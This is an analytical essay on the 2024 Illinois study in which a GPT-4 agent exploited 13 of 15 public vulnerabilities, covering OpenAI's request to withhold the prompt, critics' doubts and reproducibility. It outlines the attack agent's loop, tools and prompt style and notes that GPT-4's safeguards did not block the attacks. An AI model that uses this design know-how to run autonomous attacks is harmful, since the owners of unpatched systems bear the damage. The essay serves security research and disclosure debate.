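# The GPT-4 one-day exploit agent of Fang et al. (2024) and the prompt withheld at OpenAI's request

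## The experiment and its results

In April 2024, four researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reported that an agent built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, had exploited 13 of 15 publicly known software vulnerabilities after reading a description of each one. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act, read the result and act again. The team told OpenAI about their findings before publication. OpenAI asked them not to release the prompt, the written instructions given to the model, and they agreed to share it only on request. This is a small case of partial disclosure, in which researchers publish a finding but withhold some of the material others would need to repeat it.

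### One-day vulnerabilities and slow patching

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do something its owner did not intend. An exploit is the code or sequence of actions that takes advantage of the flaw. Once a vulnerability is public, it usually gets an entry in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE. The CVE Program's *Terminology* distinguishes the CVE ID, a label people use to confirm they mean the same flaw, from the CVE Record, the descriptive data about that flaw. The Illinois team gave their agent the kind of description found in a CVE Record.

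A one-day vulnerability is one that has been made public but remains open on systems where the patch hasn't been installed. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the maintainers don't yet know about. *Zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines the corresponding attack as one on a "previously unknown" vulnerability. Researchers who test agents use "zero-day" more loosely, for any vulnerability whose description the agent isn't given, even if that description has been public for months.

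One-days appeal to attackers because somebody else has already found the flaw and because patching is slow. For its yearly study of data breaches, Verizon examined the flaws on the US government's list of those already under attack. The 13,000 organisations in its data had fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full patch was 43 days, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The credit-rating firm Moody's found longer delays among flaws disclosed in roughly the two years before February 2026, with medians of 87 days for vulnerabilities under known attack and 107 days for the rest, according to Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026). The two studies use different data, and the gap between 43 and 87 days suggests that such figures are rough. By either estimate, an attacker with a working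 exploit a week after disclosure would find more than half of the targets still open.

Attackers do use the gap. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that exploited vulnerabilities were the way in for 31% of breaches in the latest data, ahead of stolen credentials for the first time in 19 years. But somebody has to turn the description of a flaw into actions that work against a running system, and that has taken skill and time. The Illinois team wanted to know whether a language model could do this step alone.

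### The test set

Fang et al. needed vulnerabilities that they could reproduce on their own machines. They took 14 from the CVE catalogue, all in open-source software whose old, flawed versions anyone can install. The fifteenth, ACIDRain, came from a 2017 academic paper on databases. It exploits the way some web shops handle simultaneous requests, and whether a shop is vulnerable depends on database code that visitors can't see.

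Most of the 15 vulnerabilities are familiar kinds of flaws in web applications. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a malicious script into a page that other people trust. In SQL injection, an attacker enters text in a form and the database runs it as a command. In cross-site request forgery, an attacker tricks a logged-in user into sending a request they didn't intend. The set also includes a code-execution flaw in a Python package and a flaw in container software, which isolates programs that share a machine. Eight of the 15 are rated "high" or "critical" in severity.

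Eleven of the vulnerabilities became public after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data. A model trained on a public proof of concept (a published working example of the exploit) might simply be repeating it. The team put the cutoff at 6 November 2023, but that is the day OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo, the version whose token prices the team used. OpenAI gave that model's cutoff as April 2023. The error doesn't weaken the result, because anything published after November also came out after April, so eleven is a minimum.

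The sample of 15 flaws is small, and it was not drawn at random from the catalogue, since the team chose flaws that they could reproduce. Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024) opens with the claim that such agents can exploit most public vulnerabilities affecting real-world systems. That is much too broad a claim to base on 13 successes from a hand-picked set.

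### The agent

The agent had four parts: a base model, a prompt, a framework to run the loop, and a set of tools. The whole thing came to 91 lines of code. (The team did not publish the code either, but the paper does not attribute that to OpenAI.)

The base model was the part that the team swapped out. They ran GPT-4 and nine others in the same frame.

The prompt that OpenAI asked the team to withhold was 1,056 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, which would fill a page or two. Its general character is known because the same group had described a similar prompt two months earlier. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built a GPT-4 agent to attack practice websites. Their best prompt encouraged the model to be creative, try different strategies, follow promising ones to the end and switch when one failed, because their agents tended to get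 stuck on approaches that would never work. With a detailed prompt and six background documents on web hacking, the agent solved 73.3% of its tasks within five attempts. With neither, it solved 13%, and removing just one of the two made it fail every hard task.

The agent used the ReAct framework, which alternates reasoning and action, as implemented in LangChain, a widely used open-source library. At each step, the model receives the prompt, the description of the vulnerability and a record of everything so far. It writes a short piece of reasoning and names a tool and its input. LangChain runs the tool and adds the output to the record. This repeats until the model stops.

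The agent had five tools: a web browser, a terminal, a code interpreter, a tool for creating and editing files, and web search. Critics later emphasized web search, since an agent that can search might find someone else's exploit. Several web pages were larger than the 512 kilobytes that OpenAI's interface accepted from a tool, so the agent had to pick out individual buttons and forms instead of reading the pages whole.

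All the attacks took place in a sandbox isolated from real systems, and the team checked by hand whether each attempt had worked. The agent got five attempts at each vulnerability. The main measure was pass at 5, the share of vulnerabilities it exploited at least once. Fang and colleagues had explained in February that they used this measure because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

### What GPT-4 could and could not exploit

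When given the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities in at least one of five attempts (a pass at 5 of 86.7%). It succeeded in 40% of individual attempts. It exploited all four vulnerabilities from before the cutoff and 9 of the 11 from after it. Its success on the more recent ones is hard to explain by memorisation.

The team offered an explanation for both failures. The agent failed to exploit a cross-site scripting flaw of medium severity (4.6 out of 10) in a web platform for handling security incidents because it could not work out the application's unusual navigation. It also failed to exploit a code-execution flaw in a monitoring tool, rated 9.8, and the team could only speculate that the flaw's description, which is in Chinese, was the cause. If both explanations are right, neither failure had much to do with the difficulty of the attack itself.

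The other nine models, GPT-3.5 (OpenAI's older and cheaper model) and eight open models of the period, including Meta's Llama 2 Chat, exploited none of the vulnerabilities. Their zero scores don't measure what they knew about security, because a model that can't use the tools or act on the results will fail whatever it knows. In the February experiments, many open models failed because they could not use the tools properly. One of them, OpenChat 3.5, tried to exploit the right vulnerability in about a quarter of its attempts but never completed an attack, because it made no use of the website's responses. Daniel Kang, one of the four researchers, told Dark Reading that GPT-4 seemed much better at planning, and that the team could not be sure why, since OpenAI had not released details of its training.

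The team did not test GPT-4's closest competitors at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a gap that Brinkmann (2024) noticed within days. GPT-4 was the only one of the ten tested models that could exploit the vulnerabilities, but the experiment did not establish whether Claude 3 or Gemini 1.5 Pro could too. These results are from early 2024, and newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4.

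The team also tried two open-source security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, which automatically look for known weaknesses. Both scored zero, but the team could not run some of these tests, so the scanners' scores are based on fewer tests than GPT-4's score of 13.

When the team removed the vulnerability descriptions, GPT-4's pass at 5 fell from 87% to 7%, or one vulnerability out of 15. The records of the runs suggest why. Given a flaw that combined request forgery with code execution, the agent would list several possible kinds of attack, choose one and try variations on it, but it did not go back to the list when those failed. The team concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it, and thought that subagents, each trying one kind of attack, might help. They soon built a system along those lines, and Schneier reprinted the abstract of their paper about it in *Using LLMs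 to Exploit Vulnerabilities*.

This seems to conflict with the February result, when the earlier agent solved 11 of 15 tasks, also without descriptions. The targets probably explain the difference. The February websites were built for the test and had textbook flaws, while the April set was real software with far more places to look. The 7% figure has also become outdated faster than anything else in the paper. By September 2026, Schneier (2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*) was quoting a developer whose agents had found an exploit from little more than a rumour of a flaw.

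### From 40% per attempt to 87% in five

The actual pass at 5 was 87%, compared with the 92% expected if every task had the same 40% chance of success on each attempt and attempts were independent. Under those assumptions, the chance of failing all five attempts would be 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

Uneven difficulty lowers pass at 5. If half the tasks have an 80% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none, the average is still 40%. But five attempts solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so pass at 5 is about 50%. Pass at 5 counts each task once, so repeat successes on an easy task raise the average per attempt without raising pass at 5.

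The February tasks clearly varied in difficulty. Fang and colleagues published the success rate for each of their 15 tasks, and the rates run from 100% on two easy ones to 0% on four others, with an average of 42.7%. If the tasks had been equally hard, the pass at 5 would have been 94%, or about 14 tasks, but the agent solved 11. A result that low would then occur only about once in a hundred tries. The April results are much weaker evidence. Equal difficulty predicts 13.8 tasks out of 15 (92%), and the agent solved 13 (87%). Even with equal difficulty, a result of 13 or fewer would occur about one time in three. Difficulty surely varied in April too, but the gap is too small to prove it.

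### The cost of an exploit

An average attempt cost $3.52 in fees to OpenAI. At the launch prices for GPT-4 Turbo, one cent per thousand tokens read and three cents per thousand written, that would pay for about 350,000 tokens of reading if the model wrote nothing. This is plausible for a loop that resends the whole record to the model at every step. Since 40% of attempts succeeded, the team calculated a cost of $8.80 per successful exploit ($3.52 / 0.40). They estimated that a human expert would cost $25, or 2.8 times as much, assuming half an hour of work at $50 an hour.

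The estimate of human cost is rough. The hourly rate comes from the group's February paper, which based it on a security analyst earning $100,000 a year. That paper assumed five attempts of 20 minutes each, which came to about $80 and made the agent eight times cheaper. With five attempts of half an hour each, the April figure for labour would be $125. Fang and colleagues called their February figures rough approximations, and the same description fits the April ones.

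The $8.80 is the total cost divided by the number of successful attempts, and many of those successes were repeats. The agent made five attempts at each of 15 vulnerabilities, 75 in all, at a total cost of $264. It succeeded in 40% of them, or 30 attempts, but these covered only 13 different vulnerabilities, so each vulnerability exploited cost about $20. A real attacker would stop at the first success and pay less. None of these figures includes the time people spent building the agent, setting up the targets and checking the results.

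Kang told Dark Reading that the agent did nothing an expert human couldn't do. But an expert works on one target at a time, while people using an agent can run as many copies as they can pay for.

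## What was published, what was withheld and why

### The request and the team's answer

The Illinois team was withholding prompts before OpenAI asked it to. Before publishing their website-hacking paper in February 2024, Fang and colleagues told OpenAI about the findings. They withheld the full prompt and did not identify their six background documents, but offered these details to researchers on request. They gave their own reasons for withholding them and did not mention a request from OpenAI.

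In April they followed the same steps, but this time OpenAI "explicitly requested" that they not release the prompts "to the broader public", according to *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). The paper's first version, dated 11 April 2024, already mentions the request in its ethics statement, so the team didn't add this later to answer critics.

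The team did not date the disclosure, but OpenAI probably had little time with the final results. Of the 15 vulnerabilities, 11 became public between 31 January and 18 March, so the team can't have done most of its testing on this set in January, although Axios' *AI models inch closer to hacking on their own* reported that it did. OpenAI could have seen complete results at most 24 days before the paper came out.

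The April paper contains two explanations for the missing prompt. The team cite "ethical reasons" and their own February practice when describing the agent, and OpenAI's request in the ethics statement. Both explanations can be true, but the team had withheld their previous prompt without being asked, so they would probably have withheld this one even without OpenAI's request.

OpenAI's request also left room for private sharing, since it covered only release to the broader public. In February the team had offered details to "researchers", and in April they offered the prompts "upon request" without saying to whom. They did not explain in either paper how they would judge a request, or name anyone who had received a prompt.

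Axios reports that OpenAI wanted the prompt withheld to keep bad actors from replicating the experiment. Axios doesn't attribute this explanation to a named person, and OpenAI did not respond to its request for comment. In *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*, published on the university's site, Adams (2024) quotes a general statement that OpenAI gave to The Register, a technology news site. A spokesperson said that OpenAI didn't want its tools used for malicious purposes and thanked the researchers for sharing their work. Adams doesn't link the statement to a specific one of the two papers, and the statement doesn't mention prompts.

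### What readers of the paper got

The prompt was only one of the things a reader would need to repeat the experiment.

| Component | What the team published | Reason given for withholding the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability list | All 15, with short descriptions; CVE numbers for the 14 from the catalogue | Nothing withheld |
| Framework | ReAct, implemented in LangChain, with OpenAI's Assistants API for the OpenAI models | None for the exact settings |
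| Tools | The five kinds of tool, without their exact definitions | None |
| Prompt length and character | 1,056 tokens; detailed; encourages the agent to be creative, not give up and try different approaches | Nothing withheld |
| Prompt text | Nothing; available on request | "Ethical reasons" and OpenAI's request |
| Code | Only its length, 91 lines | None |
| Run outputs | Averages, and short accounts of a few runs | None |
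| Resulting exploits | A four-step outline of the ACIDRain attack | None |

Of the items missing from this table, the team attributed only the prompts' absence to OpenAI's request. They could have published the code with the prompt removed. In February they had given a general argument for withholding code, which may also have been their reason in April, but they did not repeat it. In the April ethics statement, they defend only the withholding of "the specific details of our prompts".

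### The authors' justification

In February, Fang and colleagues said they were following a practice from traditional computer security, where researchers often describe an attack in general terms but withhold the code and detailed instructions to give others time to put defences in place. They also said the likely harm of a full release outweighed the benefits.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. When somebody reports a flaw to a software maker, secrecy normally has an end date, because the maker is working on a repair. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual period as 90 days. In the April experiment the flaws were already public, so the software makers had nothing to learn from the prompt. The remaining problem was that GPT-4 would carry out the attacks, and only OpenAI could change that. In the February paper, the team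 reported that OpenAI's interface had not blocked the attacks, and thought that people could use jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) if OpenAI started to block them. Without a repair to wait for, secrecy had no obvious end date, and the team didn't set one.

In April they also cited precedent, writing that many papers on advanced machine learning and on security leave out specific details for ethical reasons. The only example they named was *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 and won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They concluded that withholding their prompts was in line with best practices.

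The example partly fits, because the GPT-3 paper discusses deliberate misuse and OpenAI withheld the model itself, selling access through an online interface instead. But OpenAI's reasons were only partly ethical. In an explanation quoted in Tech Policy Press' *In the Name of Openness*, it said that selling access would help pay for its research, that few organisations could afford to run such large models anyway, and that an interface made it easier to respond to misuse.

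In 2020, people with access to GPT-3's interface could write their own prompts and see what the model did, but they couldn't inspect the model itself. Readers of the April 2024 paper could pay to use GPT-4, but they didn't have the prompt that had produced the result. OpenAI was also deciding what to release of its own product in 2020, whereas in 2024 it asked outside researchers to withhold their prompt.

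The GPT-3 paper shows that a celebrated paper can leave out a great deal, but it is poor evidence of an accepted practice for prompts. Kang also co-wrote the safe-harbour paper by Longpre and colleagues, which came out in March, five weeks before the exploit paper. It lists "unclear and undefined norms" among the problems facing people who test AI models, and reports that impressions varied widely on matters including whether to release prompts at all. A best practice probably had not formed by April.

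### What the prompt was worth

The best evidence on this is the February ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see how much each contributes. When Fang and colleagues removed both the detailed instructions and the background documents, GPT-4's success rate fell from 73.3% to 13%, about level with the much weaker GPT-3.5.

That drop is large, but it can't all be attributed to the prompt. Removing the documents hurt performance more than removing the detailed instructions did, and the documents were ordinary public web pages. The agent needed both to solve any of the hard tasks, so their contributions can't be cleanly separated.

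The comparison also somewhat underestimates an attacker, who would write their own detailed instructions if they didn't have the team's prompt. A more useful test would have compared the team's prompt with one that a competent stranger wrote in an afternoon, but the February experiment did not include this.

The team reported no ablation of the prompt in April, and the February figures may not carry over. The February prompt was partly meant to stop the agent getting stuck on a single line of attack, but in April the agent had the description of the flaw, which told it what kind of attack to try. The prompt was clearly not enough by itself. When the team removed the description, the agent still identified the right vulnerability in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of them.

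Fang and colleagues seem to have thought the prompt was important. They compared their agent with the one in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which appeared to perform substantially worse. They found the difference hard to understand because the details of that agent were not public, and they guessed that it was "largely due to the prompt". An obvious alternative is that the choice of model could also explain the gap, since Phuong and colleagues tested Google's Gemini models and not GPT-4. The complaint about missing details is also awkward, because Fang and colleagues did not publish their own agent, so anyone comparing the two using only the public details of theirs would have had the same problem.

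The guess is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that such agents are simple to build. As proof, the team pointed to their 91 lines of code, which included debugging and logging statements. If the prompt explained a large lead over a team at a major AI company, then building a good agent was not so simple, and the withheld page or two of text was valuable. But withholding the prompt protected very little if almost anyone could build such an agent.

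The two claims are compatible if the code was easy to write and the prompt was hard. But the published description suggests that a patient person could have approximated the prompt. The list of tools and the name of the framework were also public, and at $3.52 an attempt, testing a few drafts would not have cost much. Outsiders couldn't rule out that the withheld text contained some less obvious trick, but the team didn't claim that it did.

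On this evidence, the prompt would have saved a skilled attacker some weeks of trial and error at most, and probably less. It would have been more useful to people who couldn't write their own. Maruccia reports in *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself* that Kang expected agents to put exploitation within reach of "script-kiddies", people who run attacks that others have written. (The flaws were one-days, despite the article's title.) But such people would also have needed working code for the loop and the tools, so the missing code may have been as much of an obstacle to them as the missing prompt.

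Maruccia also reports Kang's doubts about "security through obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by keeping information about it secret. These doubts concerned the idea that security organisations might stop publishing detailed vulnerability reports so that agents would have less to work from, not the withheld prompt. Kang preferred proactive measures such as regular software updates.

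Withholding a prompt is compatible with Kang's scepticism about hiding vulnerability descriptions. Defenders need the descriptions to know what to patch and how urgently, but they don't need an attack prompt to install an update. The descriptions made the largest measured difference in the April experiment, where the agent's successes fell from 13 to one without them. The team did not measure the prompt's effect in that experiment. Because there is little evidence that withholding the prompt hindered attackers, the case for doing so has to be that defenders lost almost nothing.

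### Working under OpenAI's terms

The team also depended on OpenAI, which had made the request, because they used GPT-4 through its interface. Kang told Axios that their work technically violated GPT-4's terms of service and could get them banned from using it, though OpenAI had been responsive to their reports so far. A ban would have been a serious problem for this research because GPT-4 was the only one of the ten models they tested that could exploit any of the vulnerabilities.

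The safe-harbour paper that Kang co-wrote was about this kind of exposure. In it, Longpre and 22 co-authors asked AI companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to suspend their accounts, and would offer an appeal if it did. Longpre and colleagues include the February website-hacking paper among their examples of notable outside testing. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

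The danger was real, though perhaps not great in OpenAI's case. Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. They also wrote that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Much of their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and they acknowledged that this leaves out people whom the terms had deterred.

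In late January 2024, after reading an early draft, OpenAI had already widened its own safe harbour to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". An academic test of what GPT-4 can do to vulnerable software might well count as the second. But the authors found the scope ambiguous, and OpenAI did not reply when they emailed to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy. Kang's comment to Axios in April suggests that the wider safe harbour had not settled the matter for the Illinois team.

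None of this shows that OpenAI pressured Fang et al. They described a request and no threat, and they published their main finding, which reflected poorly on GPT-4's safeguards, after OpenAI had heard about it. Their conduct in February is also good evidence that they already believed in withholding prompts. But researchers who could lose access have a reason to agree to almost any modest request, and outsiders can't tell whether they agreed out of caution or conviction. Making the attack harder to copy might protect the public, but it would also benefit OpenAI by limiting public demonstrations of its product breaking into systems.

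An independent body could have relieved both sides of some of this burden. Longpre and colleagues proposed that universities or non-profit organisations, not the AI companies, should decide which researchers get protected access to models. The same kind of body could have held the prompt and ruled on requests for it by published criteria. Longpre and colleagues also warned that, without clear guidance, researchers may share sensitive work only with a small circle such as "close personal contacts", which makes the research harder for others to reproduce. That warning applies to the arrangement the team chose.

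Kang himself suggested restricting the model. Adams describes a "two-tiered approach", in which the public would get a limited version that could not perform the attacks and authorised developers would get a less restricted one. The team could then have published the full prompt, since the public version of GPT-4 could not have acted on it.

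## What outsiders could not check

Ten days after the paper appeared, the security researcher Chris Rohlf published a rebuttal. He had already reviewed the group's February paper in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (Rohlf, 2024), complaining that the team had released neither their prompts nor details of their test websites, and had not compared their agent with existing tools that automate the same attacks. The April paper included such a comparison, but Rohlf saw a simpler explanation for its results, one that outsiders could not rule out without the unpublished material.

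### Exploits that were already online

The agent could search the web, and Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, calls this a critical piece of information. He found public exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities, most only a few lines long. The National Vulnerability Database, a US government site that adds details and links to CVE entries, linked to all of them. The exploit for alf.io, a ticket-reservation system, seemed to consist of requesting a web address and reading a secret key from the reply. An agent that found such a page would only have to adapt and run what it read. Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 had shown it could join existing pieces of code, which he considered useful, but had not shown it could create exploits.

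The knowledge cutoff doesn't answer this objection. A cutoff limits what a model can remember from training, but not what it can look up while it works. The agent could have read about any of the 11 newer vulnerabilities during its attempts. (Rohlf searched in April, so some of the exploits he found may have gone online after the tests. Nobody outside the team can tell, because the paper doesn't date the runs.)

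The agent may not have needed to search for exploits. Kang told The Register that such agents can follow links in CVE descriptions, and The Register took "description" to mean the advisory that NIST publishes. If the agent received that whole page, it also received the links to the exploits. If so, GPT-4's success rate might have fallen sharply without the descriptions because the agent lost the explanation of the flaw, the links to exploits, or both.

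Fang and colleagues wrote that many disclosures do not give step-by-step instructions, so an attacker has to recreate them. That may be true of disclosures in general, but if Rohlf is right, it was not true of most of this set.

The best evidence against Rohlf comes from his own list. Rohlf went through the 14 catalogue entries and found no public exploit for the flaw in Peering Manager, a tool for network operators. GPT-4 exploited it anyway, and the flaw dates from March 2024, well after the cutoff. Rohlf doesn't discuss this. It is only one case, and the advisory may have given away most of the steps, but it doesn't fit an account in which the agent only copied. The agent also failed on Hertzbeat, the monitoring tool with the Chinese advisory, although Rohlf says that this advisory contains a working exploit that is easy to extract. (He had GPT-4 explain the advisory to him in detail,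 which casts doubt on the team's guess that the language was the problem.)

Rohlf thought a true test would give GPT-4 the CVE description and no internet access, and he tried this himself. GPT-4 failed because the description left out which file descriptor to use, a detail that the public exploits include. A file descriptor is a number that a running program uses to refer to an open file. Rohlf doesn't say clearly which vulnerability this was, but the missing detail fits the flaw in runc, the container software.

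Rohlf's failure is weak evidence about the agent. He describes a single vulnerability and doesn't give his prompt or the number of attempts, so his result is as hard to check as the team's. He also seems to have given GPT-4 no tools, whereas an agent with a terminal can try one number, read the error and try another. The team's agent took an average of 10.6 actions per run on runc, the fewest for any of the 15 vulnerabilities. It could have copied a one-line command from a web page in that many actions, but it could also have found a small number by trial and error.

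The difference between copying an exploit and creating one matters less to the owner of an unpatched server. On the security mailing list Dailydave, Koshy (2024) recommended Rohlf's critique as an "excellent piece". Koshy later argued in the same thread that what matters is the speed of exploiting compared with the speed of patching, and that the humans patching are losing. Koshy added that this is probably an independent issue, which seems right. An agent that fetches and runs public exploits in bulk is a threat, but attackers without an agent could already use those exploits.

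Later evidence has weakened Rohlf's wider doubts about language models. He saw little evidence that they could exploit complex vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model built 8 working exploits on its own from 18 recent Firefox security patches. But later models' abilities don't establish what GPT-4 did in early 2024.

### The case for publishing everything

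Rohlf accepted that the team were entitled to withhold their material, but did not believe that releasing any of it would put systems or people at risk. He wrote that security researchers overwhelmingly value open discussion and that hiding information only deprives defenders of what they need. He thought people should assume attackers already had similar tools.

Rohlf gave no evidence for that assumption, and his claim about defenders is hard to reconcile with his statement elsewhere in the critique that a good defence "never relies on knowledge of the exploit or tool an attacker is using". If so, defenders could manage without the prompt, but they would still need to know what the agent had done to judge how serious the threat was. Rohlf himself worried that papers without supporting data would feed a "false narrative" that AI models are dangerous for security and must be controlled.

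*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) argues that its prompts are safe to publish because they consist of well-known structures and keywords, and that their value to developers outweighs the risk. Those prompts help a model look for flaws in WordPress plugins, whereas the prompt Fang et al. withheld directed an agent that carried out attacks.

### Complaints about the missing evidence

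The technology news site The Stack showed the paper to Alex Bazhaniuk, chief technology officer of the security company Eclypsium. His immediate response was that it "shows no real evidence". He said it gave no test results and no account of how the agent carried out an exploit. The criticism about test results is unfair, since the paper reports success rates for ten models and the average number of steps for each vulnerability. He was mostly right about the missing account, because the team outlined only the ACIDRain attack from start to finish.

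Happe, Kaplan and Cito, who build attack agents themselves, ran into the same gaps when comparing their work with the group's. The 2025 version of *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) includes a table of related systems that marks three of the Illinois group's papers "no sources/prompts" under reproducibility. Happe and colleagues call the papers highly relevant but say that "their impact is reduced" because the group did not disclose essential parts of its solutions and benchmarks. They had to guess at the design of the February agent. They also write that the April agent received "exploit code" along with the description of each flaw, which the April paper doesn't say. They may have misread the paper, or the agent may in effect have got exploit code from the linked pages. Readers could have checked which if the group had published the agent's inputs.

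On the social network Nostr, a user called Taggart made a more modest request than Rohlf's. Taggart accepted the withholding of the prompts ("which, fine") but pointed out that these were all known vulnerabilities, so the team could have shown the exploits the model came up with. That request is harder to refuse, because where an exploit is already public, a second version gives attackers almost nothing, and readers could compare the two to see how much the agent had changed.

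Taggart also doubted the finding that GPT-4, without descriptions, still identified the right vulnerability 33.3% of the time, since there were only about five types to choose from. Whether this is a good objection depends on what "identified" means, which the team didn't define. If naming the type was enough, an agent that answered "cross-site scripting" every time would also score 33.3%, because five of the 15 vulnerabilities are of that type. If the agent had to find the actual weak point in the application, a third is a respectable score.

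### A percentage that doesn't fit

The same passage of the paper contains a percentage that readers can't reconstruct. The overall figure of 33.3% is 5 out of 15, but the team also reports 55.6% for the 11 vulnerabilities from after the knowledge cutoff. No whole number out of 11 gives that figure, since five would be 45.5% and six would be 54.5%. Counting individual attempts doesn't produce it either. Five attempts at each vulnerability make 55, of which 30 would be 54.5% and 31 would be 56.4%.

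Five out of nine is 55.6%, and GPT-4 exploited nine of the newer vulnerabilities when it had the descriptions. The team may have divided by the wrong total, or left out the two that GPT-4 never exploited. The number could also be left over from an earlier draft with a smaller set.

If five out of nine is right, all five vulnerabilities that GPT-4 identified were new. It identified none of the four older ones, which were more likely to have been in its training data. That would be a little surprising, but with numbers this small it could easily be chance. If GPT-4 were equally likely to identify any of the 15, all five would be new about 15% of the time.

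None of this affects the 13 successes, but a 15-row table marking which vulnerabilities GPT-4 identified would clear it up without revealing any of the prompt. The team did publish the number of steps for each vulnerability, so readers can confirm that the 15 counts average 24.3, as the paper says.

### The team's replies

The team do not seem to have answered Rohlf directly in public, and The Stack got no reply when it messaged the lead author. Three days before Rohlf's critique, Kang told Dark Reading that the agent did nothing an expert human couldn't do. He thereby conceded part of Rohlf's case, since an expert could also look up an exploit and run it.

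After the critique, Kang told Axios that many people had read the work as making "really strong statements" about what agents could do today, when the aim was to show "the trends and capabilities". That reading is understandable, since the title says that agents "can autonomously exploit" these vulnerabilities. Claims about trends also need evidence. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the vulnerabilities and GPT-3.5 exploited none, but whether that shows growing skill at writing exploits or at using a browser depends on what GPT-4 did in its successful runs.

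The group's follow-up work, in which several agents attack together without descriptions of the vulnerabilities, comes closest to answering Rohlf's objection. In a later version of *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues say they "manually ensured" that the agents did not look up the vulnerabilities with search engines or by other means. Their system exploited 42% of 14 vulnerabilities within five attempts. If readers trust the check, it answers the objection for the new system, but they can infer little from it about the April runs, which used a different set-up and included the descriptions. Zhu and colleagues also withheld their code and prompts, and said that OpenAI had asked them to keep their "agents" confidential. The request reported in April was narrower and covered only prompts.

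Security researchers who defended the April withholding are hard to find. Happe and Cito, two of the critics, come closest. In *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2026), they audited 54 papers on autonomous attack agents. Twenty-one released code, six printed prompts without the code, and 23 didn't mention availability. Only four said they withheld material or restricted access for security reasons, and two of those were by the Illinois group. Happe and Cito count such restrictions as a concrete measure against misuse, and they found concrete measures in only eight of the 54 papers. They also acknowledge that restricting access makes work harder to reproduce, which they had complained about in *LLMs as Hackers*.

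### Evidence the team could have released

Access to the prompt would have settled only some of these doubts. The table lists what each kind of evidence could have added, and its last column is a rough judgement.

| Evidence | What it could settle | What it would leave open | Help to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Whether it contained hints about particular flaws or told the agent to look for exploits | What the agent did in the runs | Saves some trial and error |
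| Code without the prompt | How the tools worked and whether anything limited web search | What the agent did in the runs | Little |
| Finished exploits | Whether they resemble public ones | How the agent arrived at them | Little where an exploit is already public |
| Redacted run logs | Which pages the agent read and what it copied | Whether it could have managed offline | Some, since they show what works |
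| Results for each vulnerability | The 55.6% figure; which flaws GPT-4 exploited reliably | How it exploited them | Almost none |
| A test without web search or links | Whether GPT-4 could work from the description alone | Whether the team judged the runs correctly | Almost none |
| Independent verification | Whether the records support the reported results | Whether the verifier is reliable | Almost none |

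The prompt would have been most useful to outsiders for repeating the experiment. Anyone could build a similar agent and turn off web search, but if it failed, they wouldn't know whether GPT-4 or their own prompt had caused the failure. Rohlf's attempt has this problem. With the original prompt, a failure would have been clearer evidence against the paper.

The logs mattered more for Rohlf's central question. At 24.3 actions per run, the 75 attempts with descriptions come to about 1,800 actions, which one person could read in a few days. Even a list of the web addresses the agent opened would have shown whether it visited the public exploits. The team would have had to redact the logs with some care, because a model's written reasoning can repeat its instructions, but they could have cut the reasoning and kept the commands and addresses.

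The test without web search was the most obvious omission. It would have cost about as much in fees as the original runs, and the team could have published the result without releasing anything sensitive. Choosing a flaw with no public exploit can also rule out the possibility that the agents copied one. Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes a more recent experiment on such a flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript. Heelan also released the code and the agents' raw data.

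If the team thought even redacted logs were too risky to publish, they could have shown them in confidence to a researcher at another university, who could have reported how many of the 13 successes involved a public exploit. That researcher could also have helped judge which runs succeeded, which the team did by hand without publishing their criteria. Success is not always obvious. In one run that Zhu and colleagues describe, the agent exploited a cross-site scripting flaw, but not the one in the CVE entry.

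## Whether withholding kept the capability from others

No public copy of the withheld prompt appears to exist, although the team offered it on request. But withholding it protected people only if attackers had no other way to get the same capability, and by 2026 they had several.

### Agents that anyone could download

Happe, Kaplan and Cito, who complained about the missing parts of the Illinois group's agents, released their own agent, hackingBuddyGPT, which attacks Linux machines. They published the source code, the test machines and the records of their runs under an open-source licence. The release also includes the prompts, since the code has to assemble them for the model.

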